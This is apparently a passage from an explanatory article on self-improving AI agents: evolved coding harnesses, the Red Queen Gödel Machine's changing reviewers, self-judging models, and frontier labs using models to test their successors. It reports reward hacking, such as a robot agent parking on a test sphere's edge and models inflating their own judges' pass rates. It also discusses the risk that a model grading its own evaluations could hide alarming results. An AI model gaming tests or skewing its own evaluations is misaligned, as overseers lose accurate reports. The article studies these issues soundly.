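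The agents evolved by both methods still beat the starting agent when only the model changed. In a separate search on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 68.3 to 73.3 per cent and the Mendel machine raised it to 78.3. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the starting agent scored 45.0 per cent and the two evolved agents scored 70.0 and 75.0. Because the same tasks had guided the search, the test shows that the harness works with another model but not that it handles new problems.

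The Darwin machine's results have aged quickly. Liu and colleagues' agent, with a fairly small open model and no evolution, solved 68.3 per cent of SWE-bench tasks at the start, already a larger share than the Darwin machine's best agent had solved in 2025.

A better harness may add less when the model is stronger. Iacob and colleagues combined hyperagents with the Huxley search and ran the result with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. During the search, the agents worked at low reasoning effort, which means the model did relatively little reasoning before it acted. At that setting, the best evolved agent passed 75.0 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 68.8 per cent for the same model in an ordinary harness. The scores were 78.6 and 76.8 per cent at medium effort, and 82.1 and 83.0 per cent at high effort. These last two differences are small enough to be chance, but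 a model that reasons for longer may have less need for the extra steps the search added.

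## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: agents that replace their own evaluators

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors let agents rewrite their own code, but people chose the benchmark used to judge which versions were better. That works well only where a good benchmark exists. No test suite can establish whether a research paper deserves publication, and a program's maintainers may reject a change that passes its tests. An AI judge can evaluate such work, but a judge that never changes may stop being useful as the agents improve. In one trial by Iacob and colleagues, agents learned to write papers for a fixed AI reviewer. The reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the final writer's papers, so its verdicts could no longer be used to distinguish a good writer from a better one.

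The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore replaces its judges as the search goes on. The name refers to biology's Red Queen hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

### Coders and reviewers in one workspace

In its coding version, the system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace is a code folder containing a coder, a code reviewer and a meta agent, and the meta agent can edit all three. The coder works on programming tasks. The reviewer reads a task and a proposed change, then accepts or rejects the change without seeing the tests. To create a new workspace, a meta agent copies an existing one and tries to improve the copy. The system chooses which workspace to copy much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, based on the pooled results of each workspace and its descendants.

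The coder and reviewer evolve together partly because they share code. In the search on the DeepSWE benchmark, 83 per cent of the accepted code changes affected both. A better tool for reading files, for example, could help both the coder and the reviewer find faults.

The system divides the search into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it freezes one reviewer, which grades every coder's work until the epoch ends, so all the coders face the same standard. Meanwhile, the challengers, which are the reviewers in other workspaces, judge cases from a ground-truth anchor, a set of cases whose correct verdicts are already known. The billing company's anchor might consist of 100 old pull requests, half accepted and half rejected by its best engineers. A reviewer would succeed on a case by agreeing with the engineers.

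At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best score on the anchor takes over, but the current reviewer stays if there is a tie. If a challenger wins, the system erases the old reviewer's verdicts on the coders because they reflect a standard that no longer applies. Suppose a coder has passed 30 of 40 tests and the old reviewer has accepted 38 of its 40 changes. The system erases the 40 verdicts, keeps the test results and recalculates the coder's score. It also keeps the changes themselves, so the new reviewer can judge them without the coder redoing the work.

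Iacob and colleagues also tried keeping the old verdicts when a new reviewer took over. The ranking of agents then hardly changed (its correlation with the earlier ranking stayed at 0.90 or above), so the new standard had little influence on the search.

Regrading old work could take a lot of computation, so the system considers replacing a reviewer only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if every checkpoint brought in a new reviewer that regraded everything, the system would regrade fewer than twice as many verdicts as the search had evaluations, because the terms of a doubling series add up to less than twice the last one. If it could replace the reviewer after every evaluation, the regrading could grow with the square of the number of evaluations.

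### Choosing the next reviewer

A challenger that has judged only a few cases may have been lucky, so the system does not compare simple averages. It uses a cautious estimate that Iacob and colleagues call best-belief:

best-belief = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

Here S is the number of anchor cases the reviewer judged correctly and F is the number it got wrong. The Beta distribution describes how likely each possible value of the reviewer's true accuracy is, given those results. The 5th percentile is the value that the true accuracy has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding, according to this distribution.

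Suppose the current reviewer has judged 80 of 100 cases correctly. Its distribution is Beta(81, 21), with a 5th percentile of about 0.73. A challenger has judged 9 of 10 correctly, which gives Beta(10, 2) and a 5th percentile of about 0.64. The current reviewer stays, although the challenger has the higher average. If the challenger went on to get 90 of 100 right, its best-belief would rise to about 0.84 and it would replace the current reviewer.

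There is also a guarantee about how much harm a replacement can do. Let Q be the share of the whole anchor that a reviewer would judge correctly, and suppose the system's estimate of Q is never wrong by more than η (the Greek letter eta). Then:

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

A new reviewer replaces the old one only if its estimate is higher. At worst, the new reviewer's estimate is η too high and the old one's is η too low, so the new reviewer could actually be up to 2η worse. With η at 3 percentage points, it could be at most 6 points worse. If both reviewers had judged every case on the anchor, η would be zero and every replacement would be a real improvement on those cases.

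The guarantee doesn't cover work that differs from the anchor. If none of the billing company's 100 old pull requests involved British dates, a new reviewer could score higher on the anchor and still be worse at spotting the fault that led to the customer's complaint.

The verdicts in the anchor can also be wrong. For each DeepSWE task, Iacob and colleagues took two patches (proposed code changes) from earlier attempts by AI models, one that passed the benchmark's own tests and one that failed, and used the test results as the verdicts. Judging by METR's study of maintainers, a reviewer that perfectly reproduced those verdicts might approve much code that a maintainer would refuse. The anchor for the Polyglot search was better in this respect because it used human reviewers' decisions on pull requests.

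Repeated use of one anchor can also lead a system to accept changes that only appear to help. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if a system considers 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that sets a new record on a noisy test, it will accept about four of them on average. Its reported score will rise even though nothing has improved. Best-belief makes such mistakes less likely when a candidate has few results, but with many challengers the winner will still tend to have been somewhat lucky.

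In the searches on DeepSWE and on research papers, reviewers could also earn credit outside the anchor. After each replacement, the system formed an adversarial pool from the work the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting that work. Half of a reviewer's score came from accuracy on the anchor's good cases, a quarter from accuracy on its bad cases, and a quarter from rejecting work in the pool. This was meant to correct reviewers that were too lenient towards AI work. But the pool can include work that the old reviewer was right to accept, so a reviewer can raise its score by being too strict.

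### Better coders and lenient reviewers

At low reasoning effort, the best coder from the Red Queen search passed 82.1 per cent of DeepSWE's held-out tasks. The best coder from the fixed-evaluator search, which combined hyperagents with the Huxley machine's method, passed 75.0 per cent. At medium and high effort, the Red Queen coder passed 85.7 per cent, also more than the fixed-evaluator coder. On Polyglot's held-out tasks, the Red Queen coder passed 71.7 per cent and the fixed-evaluator coder passed 69.9 per cent.

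These leads are small. DeepSWE had only 28 held-out tasks, so the lead at low effort was 23 tasks to 21, and on Polyglot it was 119 to 116 out of 166. Iacob and colleagues ran each kind of search once per benchmark, so chance could easily explain either result. On Polyglot, the Red Queen search used fewer tokens than the fixed-evaluator search to reach its best coder. On DeepSWE it used more, 587 million against 429 million, although the fixed-evaluator search then continued to about 2.5 billion without finding anything better.

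It is also doubtful that better reviewing produced the better DeepSWE coder. The search replaced its reviewer 11 times, but only three times before the winning coder appeared. Every new reviewer except the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, so a coder could learn very little from their verdicts.

The last reviewer, which applied each patch to a scratch copy of the code before judging it, was better than its predecessors at telling good patches from bad. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19 per cent of those that failed the tests, compared with 85 per cent for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47 per cent of the patches that passed, compared with 89 per cent for its predecessors. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of patch was 64 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for its predecessors and 50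 per cent for random guessing. The adversarial pool may have helped make the reviewer this strict, because it rewarded rejecting good patches as well as bad ones.

The attempt to build a reviewer may still have helped the coder indirectly. In the winning line, the first edit gave the reviewer a procedure for researching the repository and the coder a checklist of the behaviour each task required. A later edit added an instruction for the coder to treat reviews as possibly mistaken, and the last added a rule to write new tests without changing the existing ones. The fixed-evaluator search also produced a version of this last rule, so finding it did not require a changing reviewer.

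### Papers and proofs

The method helps more where no benchmark can score the work directly. For research papers, Iacob and colleagues anchored the reviewers to real decisions to accept or reject a paper, while the writers were scored only by the reviewers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the papers by the best Red Queen writer and 21.8 per cent of those by the fixed-evaluator writer. Finding the best Red Queen writer took about five times as many tokens as finding the fixed-evaluator one, but the panel accepted 38.8 per cent of the papers by another Red Queen writer, which took nearly the same number of tokens to find as the fixed-evaluator writer.

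One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. Without it, the acceptance rates are about 44 and 26 per cent, so the advantage does not depend on that reviewer. However, all the reviewers were AI systems, and no human expert read the papers. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5 of the best writer's 100 papers and another accepting 86.

The adversarial pool had a clearer effect here. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The reviewer that emerged after the pool was introduced accepted about 30 per cent of each, but it agreed with the human decisions on only 80 of 100 held-out papers, compared with 88 for the more lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are desirable only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody established how good the AI papers were.

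For proofs, the system evolved a prover for Olympiad mathematics problems and a grader anchored to human marks. Three AI graders gave the best evolved prover an average of 4.33 out of 7 on 20 problems. The average was 4.07 for a prover that people had designed for such problems and that had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Red Queen system's own grader was on this panel. Without it, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-built one 4.08. Judging by the averages, the system's own grader gave its prover about 4.9, nearly a point more than the other two graders did, but did not give the human-built prover a similarly higher score. The evolved prover had been selected to score well with graders from the same search, so it had probably learned to write proofs that this grader would rate highly. Even with that grader included, the evolved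 prover received full marks on 48.3 per cent of its graded proofs, compared with 55.0 per cent for the human-built prover.

The evolved prover matched a specialised system without using hand-written Olympiad procedures, which is still a respectable result. It also beat the prover from the fixed-evaluator search, which the two outside graders scored at 3.60. All these averages are uncertain because they come from 20 problems.

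### What people still fixed

A program compared the candidate reviewers and installed the winner without a person's approval. This step was therefore a closed loop, but it ran inside limits that the researchers had set.

| Part of the search | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Coders' and reviewers' instructions, tools and procedures | The meta agents |
| The meta agent's own instructions and tools | The meta agents |
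| Which reviewer was in charge | A program, by a rule that people wrote |
| Anchor cases and their correct verdicts | People, using human decisions or existing tests |
| Scoring code and the rule for replacing reviewers | People |
| Division of the data into training, validation and held-out sets | People |
| Budget, AI models and timing of replacements | People |

The meta agents could see results only from the training set. Validation results determined which agents and reviewers were best, and the held-out set was not used until the search was over. For DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues assigned each repository to a single set, so a coder could not do well on the held-out tasks just because it was familiar with the same project from earlier tasks.

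At the billing company, the person designing the evaluator would choose the old pull requests that made up the anchor, settle the correct verdicts and decide how often a reviewer could change, instead of writing the reviewer's instructions. They would need to revisit those choices as the software changed, since a reviewer could learn nothing about British customers' dates from pull requests made before the company had any.

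Evaluators that only people can change also need maintenance. In an experiment reported in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), agents wrote and tested skills for a simulated household robot, but only people could change the tests. Over 123 rounds, the agents' changes kept passing, but the robot never completed its target task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. One test counted an object as within reach if the robot was inside an imaginary sphere, so the agent learned to park the robot exactly on the sphere's edge. People had to repair the tests and their supporting software about twice for every change the system accepted.

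A rule that replaces evaluators might have found a better reach test, but only if somebody had supplied an anchor in which the robot parked on the edge and then failed to grasp the object.

### Choosing changes without running tasks

Running every new agent on a benchmark takes most of the time and money in these searches. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) removed that step. Its method, ELITE, has the model read the code of proposed changes and decide which to keep.

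In each generation, the model looks for weaknesses in the current agent, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one separately from the same starting version. It then compares the seven programs to see which improvements work well together, which duplicate or contradict one another, and which are incomplete or needlessly complicated. Finally, it writes a new agent that combines the compatible improvements. In one case, it combined a tool that read a command's complete output with another that reported whether the command had succeeded.

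The new agent can replace the old one only if it passes every check in a fixed, automatic set. The checks test whether the new agent runs, has the required connections to other software and can complete its main steps, but they don't measure how well it solves programming tasks.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, using the same starting agent and DeepSeek model. The table gives averages over three runs.

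| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley machines had used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, which gave them an advantage on that benchmark. ELITE scored nearly as well on it without running any of those tasks, and did better on the two benchmarks that no method had used. It took about 5 hours and $8 per run, while the Darwin machine took 43 hours and $45. The pattern was similar with a Qwen model, although each of the older methods had only one run with it.

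Another comparison supports the suspicion that searches overfit to their benchmarks. The researchers built seven improvements as before, but ran each on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one whole. This version scored higher than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7 per cent, but only 70.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0 per cent on Polyglot. It was also run only once.

The name "evaluation-free" is slightly misleading, because the model still evaluates the proposed changes by reading them, and people wrote the checks. Without those checks, the final agent was worse than the starting one. ELITE also can't detect when an agent that passes the checks has become less capable. In one run it accepted five new versions, and the score fell twice before finishing at 86.7 per cent. The researchers found these drops only by testing the versions afterwards.

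ELITE gives the model more control over what counts as an improvement than the Red Queen machine does, because no anchor checks the model's judgement during the search. That judgement was evidently good enough for ten generations of changes to a coding harness. If the model consistently missed some kind of fault, however, it could write one into a proposal and then overlook it when deciding what to keep.

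### When judge and worker share mistakes

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from its own verdicts. A small Qwen3 model answered each school mathematics problem four times, then judged its answers without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the cycle. A hidden check compared the model's answers with the correct ones but did not affect the training.

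The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. The arithmetic is the same as for StrongDM's satisfaction score. At the start, the judge accepted about 96 per cent of right answers and 65 per cent of wrong ones, so the pass rate was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.72. After training, it accepted more than 90 per cent of wrong answers. Since four answers in five were wrong, that change accounts for nearly all of the rise.

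A judge without a reference solution has to rely on how plausible an answer looks. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, it is likely to find its own mistakes plausible. Training then rewards the mistakes that the judge accepts, so the model learns to make more of them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate stayed roughly level and accuracy rose slightly.

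Models from other companies made many of the same errors when used as judges. A Llama model that had no part in the training accepted 48 per cent of the wrong answers before it and 57 per cent afterwards. For a Gemma model, the share rose from 76 to 92 per cent. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let through 55 per cent of the wrong ones.

Zhou made the problem severe by having the model answer without reasoning first, which is why its accuracy was so low. When the model could reason, it got 84 per cent right, and after training the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points. The pass rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers, so a judge can inflate the pass rate most on work that the model usually gets wrong. Even then, inflation isn't inevitable. In a repeat with a Gemma model, it occurred in three runs out of five.

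Something similar happened with code, without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. With only one program to choose from, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent.

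Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers to the mathematics problems when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. When it was only told to work out the solution for itself, it still accepted 72 per cent. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a finished answer had biased its verdicts.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. On the programming problems, writing its own solution first helped a medium-sized model but made the smallest one a worse judge, because most of its solutions were wrong. The remedy is also harder to apply to ordinary software, where two correct programs may look quite different. A reviewer of the billing repair could instead decide how the program should handle several dates before reading the new code. One of the DeepSWE reviewers had similarly evolved to write a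 checklist before seeing the patch, but it judged only one failing patch while it was the active reviewer, and accepted it.

An anchor helps because a judge loses marks for approving plausible mistakes, provided the anchor contains mistakes of that kind. Training can create new mistakes that the judges accept. After training, Zhou's three judges unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not unanimously accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. A set of cases from before the training might therefore miss these new errors. People could reduce this risk by regularly checking some of the system's latest work and adding it to the anchor.

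### Studies without an outside reference

Many self-improving systems have no such anchor. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 14 of their 90 studies let a system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference for the changes. In 34 of the 90, the system's own judgement or another AI judge helped guide the search.

These counts are approximate. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and nobody individually checked its work on most studies. When a person independently coded a random sample, a third reader sided with the person over the AI in 174 of 177 disagreements. A study may also have used an outside reference without mentioning it.

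When an evaluator changes, scores from before and after the change can't be compared without a fixed reference. The same problem arises when an agent deletes its failing tests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the Red Queen machine's anchor solves this problem for the reviewers, because they are all tested on the same cases, but not for the papers and proofs that the reviewers grade.

An outside grader can give false reassurance if it shares the original judge's preferences. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this with a simple formula:

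overstatement of the gain = λ × increase in the judge's bias

Here λ (lambda) is the fraction of the bias that the outside grader shares. Suppose a judge gives confident explanations higher scores, and by the end of a search this bias adds 15 points to an agent's score. If the outside grader shares 60 per cent of the bias, its results will overstate the agent's real improvement by 9 points. New test questions won't remove this error, because it comes from the grader.

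### A better agent and a better way of making agents

Even an accurate score for the final agent can't show whether the system has become better at making improvements, because a late gain may depend on the program that the procedure started from. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two starting programs that both score zero. Any procedure will improve program A by 0.1 and program B by 0.8, perhaps because B has one obvious fault. If a researcher observes the old procedure on A and the new one on B, the new one will look far better, even though the procedures are equally good and the programs started with the same score.

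A team working on a system called MetaRSI avoided this problem by giving the original and updated procedures identical copies of a program and equal budgets. The updated procedure improved its copy by 7.2 points and the original by 4.9. In a similar test by the AIDE² project, a procedure the AI had discovered finished at 0.780 and one written by people finished at 0.782, a result the researchers called inconclusive.

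Iacob and colleagues compared a search that could change its reviewers with one that could not, which is a fair test of whether changing reviewers helps produce better agents. To test whether the Red Queen Gödel Machine also became better at improving agents, they would have to give meta agents from early and late in the search the same coder to improve.

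## Frontier laboratories: models that help build and test their successors

The Darwin and Red Queen machines changed an AI model's harness but not the model. The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, use those models to help build the next ones. Some of this is ordinary software work, such as writing and reviewing code. The rest is research, which includes deciding which ideas to try, running experiments, watching for faults while a model trains, and measuring what it can do afterwards.

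Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay with internal data up to May 2026, divides the handover of AI development from people to models into five stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote all the code. Over the next two years, they copied short pieces from chatbots. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. In the fourth stage, which Anthropic considered current, agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. In the fifth, which has no date, models would design and train their own successors. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks it is possible but not inevitable.

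### What a share of code measures

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before the company first released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into its production code that its records attribute to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the records have gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 referred only to a "large majority", according to Benzinga (2026).

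Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he said the share was well over 30 per cent. OpenAI has instead reported how long its agents work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, estimated that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Infobae's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) said that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

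An agent's share of code measures how much of the text it produced. If an agent writes all ten lines of the billing repair, its share is 100 per cent, even though an engineer decided which date order to use for customers with no country on file. A line that prevents a wrong charge also counts the same as a line of routine formatting. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

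Anthropic found that the extra code had also made human review a bottleneck, and Claude now reads proposed changes before they merge. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Experienced engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is clearly useful, even though it would not have caught most of them.

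### How much research agents finish alone

Success on real assignments is a better guide than lines of code. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

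The success rate depended heavily on the task. Agents working alone succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that researchers have to supervise agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that are laborious to correct.

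METR's results on set tasks are much higher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the time horizons of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR based the difficulty of most tasks on how long testers took, but estimated it for some of the longest. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

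Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict such charts, because agents manage far shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of tasks that take a few hours, while METR's horizon is more than a day of continuous work. The two figures can both be right, because METR's tasks come with clear goals and an automatic check, whereas a researcher's request may depend on something a colleague said last week. OpenAI's figures seem more relevant for predicting how soon a company can leave research to agents, though they too are rising quickly.

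### Models that test models

Models have also started to take on evaluation. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. The Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. The model also in effect helped to design a measure of its own performance. When a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per user instruction, it wrote simple rules for spotting progress, clarifying questions and users' reactions, applied them to the session logs and reported the results.

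Anthropic made a similar disclosure that month in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on abilities and safety published with the model. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company pointed out that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, could influence the system that measures its abilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant concern for Opus 4.6, given how staff had used it and what their other tests had found.

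Suppose a company tests whether a model can break into a computer network, and 30 of 100 attempts end in an error. Somebody has to decide which errors were faults in the test software and which were failures by the model. If the model decides, it can make itself look weaker by counting software faults as its own failures, or safer by discarding attempts in which it did something alarming. An honest model could also misclassify errors, and an engineer in a hurry might not notice. The billing agent that tests its own repair raises the same problem, but here the company uses the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release.

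Models also produce some of the evidence for how well models do research. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. OpenAI used an agent to classify its researchers' tasks and included only those for which it could find a real outcome. That restriction makes errors less likely but may leave out the work that is hardest to judge.

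Models still seem to have difficulty designing new evaluations. METR asked models to design evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Academic systems such as the Red Queen machine replace their own evaluators but rely on an anchor that people supply.

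### How much faster one company is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the combined effect of this help. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was AECI, an Anthropic index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Before October 2025 the index rose by about 15 points a year, and afterwards by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

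The data included three new models that Anthropic had not released. These matter because someone who saw only the public models could explain the same scores by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate also depends on how METR rates the difficulty of test questions. Under other assumptions it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

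METR then had to work out how much of this was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

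Staff reported much larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. Such answers are hard to interpret. In March, the median answer for an earlier model was about four times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything.

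Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that research moved 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process becomes faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that improves, and s is how much faster that part becomes. Suppose staff work originally takes 55 per cent of the time needed for an advance, and waiting for computer experiments takes the rest. If staff work becomes 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about twice as fast, which would fit METR's result. Even if staff work became infinitely fast, the overall speed-up would be only about 2.2 times, unless the company also ran fewer or faster experiments.

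The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's report to estimate how much AI alone has sped up progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 1.7 times the historical pace. METR's central figures put overall progress at 1.9 times the historical pace and attribute 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, to AI. With an overall rate of 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.24, and with a rate of 3 it gives 2.6. The estimate is therefore as uncertain as METR's figures, which include a guess about AI's share.

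The group also changed its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said their forecasts had hardly changed.

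They used several methods for the new forecast. Extending the recent trend in the quality of models' research judgement gave the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent, so this last forecast depends on futures that were unlikely under the model. The agreement between methods is also weaker support than it seems, because several of them start from data about the same company.

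In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He finds it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become the limit.

### Who chooses what to study

People at both companies still choose the goals of the research. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. Researchers often call this ability research taste, which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI says people set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

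OpenAI's records give some support to the view that this is a distinctively human job. Its researchers credited people with every core idea they named in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, the first and largest stage of training. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. High-level planning also made up very little of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence because deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines.

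The pattern had changed slightly by GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said that a person came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

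Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It found 129 points between January and March 2026 where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation. It gave Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51 per cent of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's was better 64 per cent.

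Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In another 127 cases where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The comparison between models is more informative, and suggests that newer ones are better at choosing the next step.

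In a larger trial, Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

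Anthropic also argues that research taste may matter less than people assume. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If models do that work, a few people could direct far more research than before. This is plausible, and METR found that Anthropic's speed-up so far had come mainly from AI assisting people rather than from fully autonomous work. But when each person directs more research, a badly chosen direction wastes more work.

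The disagreement is easier to resolve if "direction" is treated as more than one job. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-improving systems, distinguish checking whether a result is good from deciding what is worth evaluating. A company can train models to check results wherever it has reliable tests or past outcomes. It has no equivalent data for deciding what is worth evaluating, because the value of a research programme may not become clear for years. Models are already taking over the choice of the next experiment within a project, but there is much less evidence that they can choose the project or define success.

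### When the safety frameworks apply

Frontier laboratories have written policies that require stronger precautions once AI can greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for reaching that point in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating that research, not to more computing power or other inputs. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development.

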